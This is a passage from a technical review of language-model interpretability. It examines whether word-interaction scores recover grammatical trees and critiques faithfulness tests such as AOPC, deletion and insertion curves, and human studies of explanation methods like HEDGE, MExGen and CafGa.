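| Hol-PCFG | 64.6 | Yamaki and colleagues |
| Hol-PCFG with paraphrases | 68.1 | Yamaki and colleagues |
| Highest possible for binary trees | 84.3 | Yamaki and colleagues |

The best tree from a model's internal signals beats the right-branching tree by about 9 points, but only with the added preference. Hol-PCFG, an unsupervised parser, beats the right-branching tree by almost 29 points. An unsupervised parser is therefore the better choice for getting grammatical structure without a treebank, at least in English. But its trees come from its own grammar and don't show how any particular language model processes a sentence.

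Structure-inducing language models are designed to provide both. Like other language models, they learn to predict words, but part of the network has to build a tree and use it for the predictions. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three such designs on about 100 million tokens of English, running each three times and varying only the random starting point and the order of the data.

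The trees changed from run to run. For GPST, the design that did best overall, the similarity to left-branching trees was 16%, 30% and 40% in the three runs. StructFormer, which produces dependencies, agreed with a parser on only 14% to 26% of heads. The models were also trained on artificial languages of nested brackets, where the true structure is known. GPST recovered about 88% of the groups in a language with 64 types of bracket, but StructFormer found fewer than 8% of the links.

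Building a tree into the network did not make it better at grammar either. In tests on pairs of English sentences where only one was grammatical, an ordinary transformer trained on the same text gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 76.3% of cases. The three structure-inducing models did so in 69.8% to 73.5% of cases.

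## Whether strong interactions fall on grammatical relations

Building a tree from interaction scores only makes sense if words with a grammatical link interact more strongly than words without one. Researchers can check this before building a tree by scoring every pair of words in a sentence and seeing whether the high scores fall on the pairs that a dependency tree links.

If strong interactions don't fall on grammatical relations, either the model doesn't use grammar or the formula fails to capture what the model does. Jumelet and Zuidema could tell which was true because they began with artificial languages whose rules they knew.

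### Average relative rank

They generated strings from a small grammar, made corrupted copies with as few changes as possible, and trained networks to tell the two apart. The networks were tiny, with one layer and a hidden state of 20 numbers, and they classified every string correctly, including those held back from training. The published figures come from LSTMs, but transformers gave similar results.

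To grade an explanation method, Jumelet and Zuidema introduced the average relative rank (ARR). For each word or symbol i, they rank its interactions with the others from weakest to strongest and look up the position of the partner j that the grammar links to it:

ARR = average over linked pairs (i, j) of [ rank of j among the partners of i / highest possible rank ]

The weakest partner has rank 0. Suppose *morning*, in *I prefer a morning flight*, has interaction scores of 0.1 with *I*, 0.3 with *prefer*, 0.2 with *a* and 0.6 with its head, *flight*. The head has the highest rank, 3, so *morning* gets 3/3 = 1. If *prefer* scored 0.7 instead, *flight* would have rank 2 and *morning* would get 2/3. An ARR of 1 means the correct partner always has the highest score, and random scores give about 0.5.

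### Two languages with known rules

The simpler language consists of strings of the letters a, b and c whose first two letters are the same. For example, aabcb is well formed and cabcb is not. Nothing after the second letter matters, so a faithful method should always find the strongest interaction between the first two letters.

The table shows each method's ARR with three kinds of replacement input. For the sampled strings, each method computes scores using each string as the replacement, then averages them.

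| Method | All zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Every method in the table finds the rule perfectly with at least one type of replacement, but none does with zeros. Group ablation goes from chance to a perfect score when well-formed strings replace the zeros, while Archipelago needs corrupted strings. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested the plain Hessian, which squares the model's second derivative and needs no replacement. It scored 0.93, but only 0.66 when they multiplied the derivative by the input instead of squaring it.

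The second language consists of strings of up to 20 symbols, made from two types of bracket that must nest properly, up to four levels deep. Corrupted strings have one wrong bracket. Each bracket should interact most with its matching bracket, which may be many symbols away. This is closer to syntax, where a verb can be far from its subject.

| Replacement input | Group ablation | Archipelago | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
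|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Same bracket, other type | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| Symbols sampled by frequency | 0.822 | – | 0.876 | 0.881 | – |
| Symbols sampled by frequency at that position | 0.821 | – | 0.885 | 0.906 | – |
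| Missing symbols sampled together | 0.938 | – | 0.923 | 0.952 | – |
| Symbols sampled to fit the rest | 0.956 | – | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |

With the same network and formula, the Shapley interaction index scores 0.555, hardly better than chance, when the baseline is zeros, and 1.000 when the baseline swaps round and square brackets. The plain Hessian scores 0.413 here, worse than chance, and its variant scores 0.542.

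### Why the replacement matters so much

A small calculation shows how this can happen for the string `( ) [ ]` and an ideal recogniser that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others.

Suppose first that the recogniser rejects any string containing the replacement symbol. It then outputs 1 only when all four brackets are present. For any pair, the difference d from the formulas for interaction scores is 1 when both other brackets are present and 0 otherwise. The context with both present has a weight of 1/3 for a string of four, so all six pairs get an index of 1/3. The matching pairs therefore cannot stand out, however the recogniser processes brackets.

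Now suppose each missing bracket is replaced with one of the other type that faces the same way. Replacing both halves of the first pair gives `[ ] [ ]`, which is still well formed, but replacing only one half gives a mismatch. For the matching pair, d is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when the other pair is intact or wholly replaced, and 0 when it is half replaced, so the index is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. For the first and third brackets, which don't match, d is 1 in two contexts and −1 in the other two, so the index is only 1/3.

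A network that never saw zeros in training may not simply reject them, but the calculation shows why a neutral replacement can fail to reveal a rule that the model follows perfectly. The calculation also raises a doubt about group ablation. Under the printed formula, a matching pair should get the lowest score when brackets are swapped, because replacing both brackets leaves the output unchanged. The reported ARR of 1.000 therefore suggests that the experiment used the opposite sign.

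The mapped replacement works because its designer already knew the grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that the English equivalent is unclear. Jian and Reddy's word substitutions come fairly close.

Sampling replacement symbols that fit the rest of the string makes fewer assumptions. With these replacements, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.989 on brackets and 1.000 on a third language made of palindromes. But this sampling was possible only because the languages were small enough to generate every string up to a certain length and pick the ones that matched. For English, a masked model would have to do the sampling, and its own grammar could affect the scores, as described earlier.

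### RoBERTa and grammatical acceptability

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested the same methods on English. They used RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, after further training on CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They took each sentence's dependency tree from a parser and checked whether each word except the root interacted most with its head.

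They dropped sentences containing words that the model splits into several tokens. They also dropped sentences longer than 14 tokens to compute the Shapley scores exactly. About 60% of the sentences remained. They left out Archipelago, which puts each word into a single group, because several words can depend on the same head.

| Method | All zeros | Padding token | Words sampled by frequency | Missing words sampled together |
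|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The best result, 0.757, is well above chance, but it means that in a 14-word sentence about three other words, on average, rank above a word's head. A tree that links every word to its strongest partner would therefore contain many wrong links.

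The results on artificial languages were a poor guide to which method would do best on English. For the Shapley scores, replacing missing words with zeros worked worst on brackets but best on English. Group ablation with the missing words sampled together scored 0.938 on brackets and 0.491 on English. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either success on artificial languages doesn't carry over, or it does and RoBERTa relies less on dependency structure than expected. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

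A test bed close to English might help show whether strong interactions fall on grammatical relations. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes a grammar of more than 2 million rules, extracted from automatically parsed English text and used to generate training data. This data has something like the variety of real English, but the experimenter knows the grammar behind every sentence.

Sentence length helps interpret the RoBERTa result. For group ablation with padding, ARR had a Spearman correlation (a rank correlation from −1 to 1) of −0.38 with sentence length, so heads stood out less in longer sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema consider this unsurprising, since each word in a longer sentence has more possible partners. But relative rank already accounts for the number of partners, and random scores average about 0.5 at any length. The drop therefore suggests that the method identifies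 grammatical relations less well in longer sentences, even though sentences were limited to 14 tokens.

The other correlation, 0.14, is between ARR and the model's judgement of whether a sentence is acceptable. If RoBERTa relied on dependency structure to make this judgement, one might expect a stronger correlation. This one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the rankings, and Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that the extracted structure only partly drives the model's understanding of the sentence.

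The reference trees are uncertain too, because they come from a parser, not a treebank. The selection also appears to include unacceptable sentences, and the correct tree for an ungrammatical sentence is not obvious.

### What distance alone would score

Jumelet and Zuidema compared their methods only with chance. They did not test a rule that ignores the model and gives nearer words higher scores. Such a rule would be a baseline for ARR, as a tree linking neighbouring words is for extracted trees. It could beat chance because many heads are close to their dependents.

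The paper shows one sentence with a high score, *I mixed the sugar into the butter*, for which group ablation with padding reaches 0.93. Scoring the sentence by distance alone, and giving tied words their average rank, produces the following.

| Word | Head | Distance to head | Relative rank of head by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1 | 1.0 |
| the | sugar | 1 | 0.9 |
| sugar | mixed | 2 | 0.5 |
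| into | mixed | 3 | 0.2 |
| the | butter | 1 | 0.9 |
| butter | into | 2 | 0.8 |

The average is 0.72. RoBERTa's scores help here, most likely on words such as *into*, whose head is three words away, but almost half of the gap between chance and 0.93 can be closed without a model.

A rough estimate for English in general gives about the same result. In a ten-word sentence, a head right next to its dependent usually gets a relative rank of 0.94 by distance alone. Hoover and colleagues found that 49% of links in newspaper sentences join neighbours. If ranking by distance did no better than chance on the other links, it would average 0.49 × 0.94 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.72. Only three of the 14 combinations of method and replacement in the RoBERTa table score higher, by at most 0.04. The estimate is too crude to show that distance does as well as RoBERTa, but it means the gap between 0.5 and 0.757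 does not measure how much syntax the scores contain.

Hoover and colleagues built trees from a different score and found a similar result. Their best model at finding links between non-adjacent words, the base version of XLNet, recovered only 25% of those links.

### Holding distance constant

Researchers can separate the effect of grammar from that of distance by comparing word pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence. In *I prefer a morning flight*, *prefer* and *a* are neighbours, and so are *morning* and *flight*. But in the dependency tree, *morning* depends directly on *flight*, while the path from *prefer* to *a* goes through *flight*. The syntactic distance is the number of links on the path, so it is 1 for *morning* and *flight* and 2 for *prefer* and *a*. If grammar affects the strength of interactions, *morning* and *flight* should interact more strongly than *prefer*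 and *a*.

Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez made this comparison for an LSTM in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*. Their score, decompositional interdependence, uses contextual decomposition to get the part of the hidden state that comes from word A alone, from word B alone, and from the two together:

DI(A, B) = ‖ h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) ‖ / ‖ h(A and B) ‖

If the separate parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the joint part is (1, 2), the joint part minus the sum of the separate parts is (0, 1), and DI is 1 / 2.24 = 0.45. If the separate parts add up to the joint part, DI is 0. The method uses the hidden state at the later of the two words, the first point at which the network has processed both.

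They trained a one-layer LSTM to predict the next word on Wikipedia text and computed DI on a hand-annotated English treebank. Words close together in the sentence had a higher DI than words far apart. Among pairs at the same distance in the sentence, DI generally fell as syntactic distance grew. They also separated open word classes, such as nouns and adjectives, from closed classes, such as articles and prepositions, because the two groups differ in predictability. The pattern appeared in both groups and was clearer for words further apart.

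This is better evidence for a link with grammar than an ARR above 0.5. But the results are graphs of averages, which don't show how often the syntactically closer pair interacts more strongly. Saphra and Lopez also warn that English syntax is predictable, with its preference for right-branching, and that some effects might differ in languages with another word order.

Another of their experiments shows that familiarity with a sequence can also strengthen an interaction. They trained LSTMs on random symbols in which a special opening symbol always led to a special closing symbol a few positions later, like *either* and *or* in English. The sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere in the training data in one version, but not in the other. The rule was the same in both, but the opening symbol had a much higher DI with the sequence after it when that sequence was familiar.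 So interaction scores may partly reflect which phrases a model has memorised.

### A finding that changed between versions

Singhvi and colleagues asked the same question about transformers, using BERT and the autoregressive model GPT-2. They controlled for the distance between the two words and the distance from the nearer of them to the word the model is predicting. When GPT-2 predicts what follows *I prefer a morning flight*, *prefer* and *flight* are three positions apart and *flight* is one position from the prediction.

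Interaction scores in GPT-2 and BERT fall steadily as the two words get farther apart or farther from the word being predicted. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) call such surface differences in position the dominant factor in interaction, and suggest that models treat distant context more like an unordered bag of words. A tree built from these scores will therefore mostly join neighbouring words. The same pair of words can also interact strongly when the model predicts the next word and weakly when it predicts one several positions later, so a pair has no single score unless someone chooses a prediction or averages over several.

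Within each combination of the two distances, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between syntactic distance and interaction score. A negative value means that words closer in the dependency tree interact more. An early abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, and the 2024 preprint both associate masked models with syntax and autoregressive models with recency, but the version published in 2025 reports the opposite.

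| | 2024 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| GPT-2 | negative correlations, weaker than BERT's | −0.05 to −0.09 in all 15 significant cases |
| BERT | negative correlations, stronger for distant pairs | 5 negative and 5 positive, from −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Stated conclusion | masked models rely more on syntax | autoregressive models encode syntax in their interactions |

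Both use the same models, Wikipedia text and parser. One known difference is the length limit. Cutting a sentence after 20 tokens may affect BERT more, because GPT-2 never uses later words. If the parser saw the whole sentence, a path in the dependency tree could also run through a word that the cut removed.

The estimation method may also differ. The 2025 paper describes sampling random orders in which to add the words, while the preprint mentions only an approximation based on the difference d. Both print a formula that divides by a quantity that is zero under their own definition of the Shapley value, so a reader can't work out the exact score from either text. Since several things changed at once and the 2025 paper doesn't discuss the reversal, its cause is unknown.

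Both versions also interpret their result in nearly the same words, as a sign that interactions offer a syntactic alternative to the way autoregressive models track distance. The 2024 version uses this idea to explain why BERT was more sensitive to syntax, and the 2025 version uses it to explain why GPT-2 was. Because the same explanation is given for opposite results, it isn't evidence for either.

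### How much a correlation of −0.09 supports

The 2025 paper calls GPT-2's correlation of −0.09 strong, but that correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the rankings. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the syntactically closer of two pairs would have the higher interaction score roughly 53 times out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of −0.05, it would be roughly 52 times.

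Such small effects can still be statistically significant in a large sample. A correlation of 0.02, the smallest in BERT's results, needs at least about 9,600 word pairs to pass the usual threshold. The pairs are not fully independent because many come from the same sentence, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test's estimate.

GPT-2's result is unlikely to be chance, because the sign is consistent across 15 combinations of distances. The result supports the claim that interactions in GPT-2 contain a little syntactic information beyond what distance explains, but it doesn't justify building trees from them. At each merge, the rule would have to tell the right pair from wrong ones at about the same distance, and the scores hardly help with that. For BERT, the signs are mixed, so the scores would help at some distances and mislead at others. Singhvi and colleagues list the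 reliance on correlations as a limitation, and suggest testing whether interactions have any causal effect on how a model handles structure.

### Idioms and split words

The clearest result in the 2025 paper concerns meaning. Singhvi and colleagues used a program to mark multiword expressions and found that pairs of tokens within them interacted more strongly than other pairs at the same distance, in both GPT-2 and BERT. Interactions were stronger in expressions like *close call*, whose words lose their usual meanings, than in those like *near miss*, whose words often occur together but mostly keep their meanings.

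This result also varied between versions, but its basic direction stayed the same. The early abstract reported a weaker effect in masked models. In the preprint, the effect held at all distances in BERT, but in GPT-2 only when the words were further apart and further from the prediction. The 2025 paper reports it for both models across distances.

*Close call* and *near miss* are both an adjective followed by a noun, so a score that measured only grammar would treat them alike. Because the scores also respond to meaning, a tree-building method that merges the strongest pair first will tend to form idioms early and ordinary phrases later. The idiom *break a leg* is also a verb phrase, so its outer group may match the grammar even if it forms for reasons that have little to do with syntax.

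Words split into several tokens cause a different problem. The preprint tested a multilingual masked model on English, German and Turkish and found that neighbouring tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the rest of the word makes each piece predictable, so the piece adds little information. Interactions were stronger where the model was less certain of its prediction, which is consistent with this explanation.

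A method that merges tokens by their interaction scores could therefore join a piece of one word to a neighbouring word before joining it to the rest of its own. The low scores between pieces of the same word may also have affected the correlations with syntax, because Singhvi and colleagues gave these pairs a syntactic distance of zero. If such pairs interact weakly in BERT, they push the correlation towards positive values.

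Excluding split words, as Jumelet and Zuidema did, avoids the problem but leaves out many longer and rarer words. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025), which uses interactions between word pairs in RoBERTa to look for recurring grammatical patterns, is also limited to single-token words. This limit still leaves plenty of sentences in English, but it would remove far more in a language whose words regularly consist of many parts.

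## Whether the trees explain the prediction

An explanation tree can differ from a sentence's grammatical structure and still show which groups of words a prediction depends on, so weak agreement between interaction scores and grammar does not determine whether the trees are good explanations. The usual test of an explanation is to remove the words it ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the change should be large.

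### Deletion and insertion tests

For HEDGE, the method that splits a text at its weakest interaction, Chen and colleagues use two such tests. Both compare a text x with x′, a copy without the top k% of words, and average over N texts:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [ p(x) − p(x′) ]

log-odds(k) = (1/N) Σ log [ p(x′) / p(x) ]

Here p is the probability of the label the model predicted for the full text. AOPC deletes the words, and log-odds replaces them with padding tokens. A faithful explanation should have a high AOPC and a strongly negative log-odds score. Both names are misleading. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", but Chen and colleagues' formula gives a single point on the curve for each value of k, and their log-odds score compares probabilities, not odds.

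In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) plot the whole deletion curve and add an insertion curve, which starts from an empty text and puts the words back in order of importance. At each step they measure how far the model's output is from its original output. A faithful explanation should have a large area under the deletion curve and a small one under the insertion curve.

Suppose a sentiment model gives *not a bad film* a 0.90 probability of being positive. Ranking A orders the words *not, bad, film, a*, and ranking B orders them *bad, film, not, a*. The table shows the probability of "positive" after each step.

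| Words removed or added | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For ranking A, AOPC(25) is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the log-odds score is log(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.2. AOPC(50) is only 0.40, because the text is neutral once both *not* and *bad* are gone. Removing more of the important words can therefore lower AOPC.

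The deletion areas are 0.45 for A and 0.39 for B, and the insertion areas are 0.19 for A and 0.45 for B. Insertion separates the rankings more clearly here because removing either *not* or *bad* is enough to lose the positive rating, while restoring it requires adding both. Insertion is therefore the more useful test for an explanation that consists of groups.

### Results for three methods

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT, using short film reviews from SST-2 and longer ones from IMDB. The table gives the AOPC of HEDGE and the strongest competing method with 20% of the words deleted.

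| Method | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, CNN | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |

HEDGE comes first in every column, by between 0.007 and 0.056. With smaller values of k, leave-one-out sometimes did better.

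These figures give no information about HEDGE's trees. For this test, Chen and colleagues ranked the single words at the bottom of the tree. Each word's importance score comes from the model's output for that word alone and doesn't depend on how the tree groups the words, so a random tree would get exactly the same AOPC.

Their cohesion score does test a group, by scattering the words of the highest-scoring span to random places in the sentence 100 times and averaging the drop in the predicted label's probability. For the LSTM, the drop for HEDGE's spans was 0.020 on SST-2 and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for spans from Singh and colleagues' agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). For BERT, the drops for HEDGE's spans were 0.124 and 0.103. But scattering a span also disrupts the rest of the sentence, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for a random span of the same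 length, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the choice of span.

Ju and colleagues, whose method can join distant words, let the groups affect the test. They sort all groups in the tree by score and remove the highest-scoring ones until they reach 10% or 20% of the words, skipping any group that is too large for the remaining allowance. Their model was BERT, and their data were SST-2 and MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over both datasets, both percentages, and both deletion and padding, the probability of the predicted label fell by the following amounts:

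| Method | Average drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ACD | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 |
| LIME | 62.5 |
| Ju and colleagues' tree with leave-one-out scores | 63.6 |
| Ju and colleagues' tree with LIME scores | 68.5 |

Adding a tree raised the result by 11 points for leave-one-out and by 6 for LIME. Ju and colleagues also kept the leave-one-out scores and changed only the tree, which gave the clearest evidence that the choice of groups matters. Merging groups at random was slightly better than using no tree on SST-2 and made almost no difference on MNLI. Merging neighbouring groups did better, and allowing any two groups to merge did best.

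Still, AOPC measures almost the same thing as leave-one-out, which scores a group by how much the output changes without it. A tree adds groups to choose from, so one of them is more likely to have a large effect when removed. This may be why even random trees helped on SST-2, where sentences are short. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

For PE, the method that uses hyperbolic distances, Chen, Li and colleagues report much larger gains. They tested BERT on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, and on Yelp reviews. Averaged over deleting 10% and 20% of the words, PE scored 0.328 on film reviews, compared with 0.135 for the best competing method, and 0.217 on questions, compared with about 0.10. But PE also ranks single words in this test, so the tree has no effect on the result.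 A word's score is the change in the model's output when the word is removed, minus the word's weighted distances from the predicted label and from the centre of the syntax projection.

The figures also differ between papers. With 20% of the words deleted from SST-2 reviews, LIME's AOPC for BERT is 0.134 in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 0.558 in Ju and colleagues'. LIME scores far below HEDGE in the first paper but above it in the second, where HEDGE scores 0.441. Ju and colleagues' tree with leave-one-out scores reaches 0.563 on SST-2 in their own paper but 0.117 on Rotten Tomatoes in the PE paper, although both datasets draw on the same collection of reviews. Each team trained its own BERT and chose its own settings, and the differences between papers are far larger than HEDGE's lead of a few hundredths.

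### Text with pieces missing

A model that reacts strongly to a mutilated sentence may be reacting to the damage rather than to the loss of an important word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this might be a problem. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model from Google, one with extra training on the classification task and one with only general training in following instructions. They counted a text as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.

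Three attribution methods each ranked the words in SST-2 reviews. The table shows the share of texts that were abnormal after changes to the highest-ranked words, given as a range across the three methods.

| Change to the text | Task-trained Gemma | Instruction-trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the words | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replace them with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Let another language model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

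The last row shows Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's proposed solution. They hide the top 10% of words and ask a specially trained language model to fill the gaps so that the prediction changes. If it doesn't change, they hide another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. An attribution method counts as more faithful if replacing fewer words changes the prediction.

For the task-trained Gemma, erasing, masking and rewriting gave similar rankings of the attribution methods. For the instruction-trained version, only the rankings from the three rewriting models agreed with one another. The ranking that a deletion test gives on an instruction-trained model may therefore depend on how the researcher removed the words.

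This objection is weaker against the results for HEDGE, PE and Ju and colleagues' method, which were all tested on classifiers trained for the task. It still applies because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low rates partly to task training, which makes a model less sensitive to unusual text. A less sensitive model can still predict poorly on fragments, as did the LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained on mislabelled single words.

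Some widely used attribution methods also do poorly on the rewriting test. On SST-2, with one of the rewriting models, flipping the task-trained Gemma's prediction took changes to 33.5% of the words when they were chosen by gradient size, 44.1% when chosen by KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, and 44.6% when chosen at random. For the instruction-trained Gemma, the best method needed 40.8%, compared with 44.8% for random words. These averages count texts whose prediction never changed as 50%, which compresses the differences between methods. The rewriting model may also exploit shortcuts in the classifier that have little to do with the highlighted words.

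### Preferences for positions and words

Attribution methods can also favour certain positions or words in a text, whatever the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, isolated these preferences by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance, so over many sequences each position should be equally likely to contain the top-ranked token.

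They compared six attribution methods, with ten training runs for each model, and used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the positions of the top-ranked tokens departed from an even spread. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. On sequences of commas and full stops, the plain gradient method had a distance of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. LIME had distances of 0.23 and 0.07, respectively. The gradient method also had the strongest word preference, at 0.56, for ModernBERT on sequences of different punctuation marks. Averaged over the six methods, ModernBERT usually had the weaker position preference and BERT the weaker word preference.

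Kamp and colleagues then checked whether two standard tests of faithfulness would reveal the problem:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words only)

Comprehensiveness makes the same comparison as AOPC. Sufficiency keeps only the top words, like an early step on an insertion curve. On the sequences of different punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for every method, so they did not single out the heavily biased gradient method. The model was guessing on these sequences, so its output barely changed whatever Kamp and colleagues removed. The near-zero sufficiency scores were therefore not a sign of faithful explanations, as they normally would be.

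They repeated the experiment on real text with models that had learned their task almost perfectly. Half of the inputs were three sentences that state a cause and effect, and the other half were three sentences that do not. The dataset included all six orders of each set. BERT's attributions favored the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's showed weaker position preferences overall. Since the models were accurate, these preferences may come partly from the models, so the comparison between attribution methods is better evidence of bias in the methods.

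A bias toward certain word positions can distort an explanation tree. If a method treats the first words of a sentence as unusually separate from the rest, a splitting algorithm will tend to cut them off first, producing a right-branching tree that looks grammatical in English. Ju and colleagues' formula gives some protection because it uses the change in a word's score when another group is missing, so a fixed bias toward that word would cancel out. The bias would still affect which groups the explanation highlights as important.

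### Studies with people

Because automatic tests have these weaknesses, researchers have also asked people to use the explanations. Singh and colleagues had people pick the more accurate of two models by looking at ACD trees. This task had a correct answer, so it tested more than whether the trees looked convincing.

Chen and colleagues also used a task with a correct answer. Nine crowd workers saw the highest-scoring word or phrase, up to five words long, from each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed what the LSTM had predicted. Their guesses matched the prediction in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. HEDGE's lead over LIME is small for 100 reviews, and LIME has no tree. The workers did not see HEDGE's tree, so the study shows that HEDGE picks informative phrases but doesn't test whether the tree helps people.

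HEDGE's phrases were less helpful for explaining BERT, the most accurate of the three classifiers. BERT was 97% accurate, but people who saw the phrases guessed its predictions correctly only 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It could also mean that BERT relies more on combinations of words that don't fit into one short phrase.

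### Phrases from a parser and phrases chosen by hand

Explanations of long texts need larger units than words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which explains a model's summaries and answers to questions. It scores paragraphs or sentences first, then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. An explanation can therefore score most of an article by sentence and a few important sentences by phrase or word.

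The phrases come from a parser. MExGen uses spaCy to get a dependency tree and starts from the root. Each dependent's subtree becomes a phrase if it has at most ten tokens; otherwise, the procedure divides it in the same way. For *I prefer a morning flight*, this gives *I*, *prefer* and *a morning flight*. A second pass joins some fragments, such as a lone preposition and the words that depend on it. The language model determines the scores but not where the phrases begin and end.

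To score a unit, MExGen removes it and measures how much the generated text changes. It can measure this with the model's probability of producing its original output or, if only text is available, the similarity between the old and new outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with PartitionSHAP, which divides text into spans by its own procedure and gives every token in a span the same score. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, removing the 20% of tokens that MExGen scored highest changed the output more than removing PartitionSHAP's top 20%.

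They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, who compared explanations of summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model. The answers did not follow the automatic results:

| Comparison | Automatic test | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Two MExGen scoring algorithms, C-LIME and L-SHAP | almost equal (13.6 and 13.8) | C-LIME seemed significantly more faithful |
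| C-LIME and PartitionSHAP | C-LIME clearly better (13.6 and 9.4) | no significant difference |
| Scores from probabilities and from text similarity | probabilities held up best across different measures | 57% found similarity more faithful, 35% probabilities |

Practitioners also had no significant preference between explanations with only sentences and explanations that included phrases, choosing the ones with phrases in 56% of cases. Their ratings reflect how faithful an explanation looked, and they had no way to check it against the model.

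CafGa, an interactive tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users group words or phrases themselves, then uses KernelSHAP to score each group as one unit. It also displays the deletion and insertion curves, so users can see whether a new grouping explains the model better. In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly recommended against a restaurant for someone who dislikes raw meat. A user first scored whole sentences, then separated *specialize in steak tartare* and *signature and only dish* from the rest, which raised the fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues point out that smaller groups tend to raise this score anyway, so the gain doesn't show that these particular phrases were the right ones.

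Ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used CafGa to create explanations for tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. Four experts then compared these with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP for the same inputs. They judged the hand-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%, without basing their choice on curves or other evidence of which was more faithful. The hand-made explanations did best on questions that require combining several facts, where they were judged most helpful in 75% of comparisons.

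The experts preferred groups that a person had chosen for the question at hand to MExGen's phrases, which came from a parser. This result rests on about 40 judgements by four people. The three explanations also used different scoring algorithms, so the preference may not be due to the groups alone. The result is still a reason not to assume that a parser's phrases are the most readable units.

### When grammar and faithfulness come apart

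A tree can match a sentence's grammar and still be unfaithful to the model, because the model may rely on a combination of words from different phrases. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains both *not* and *good* (in any position), 0.1 if it contains *good* without *not*, and 0.5 otherwise. It would misclassify *not cheap but good* as negative.

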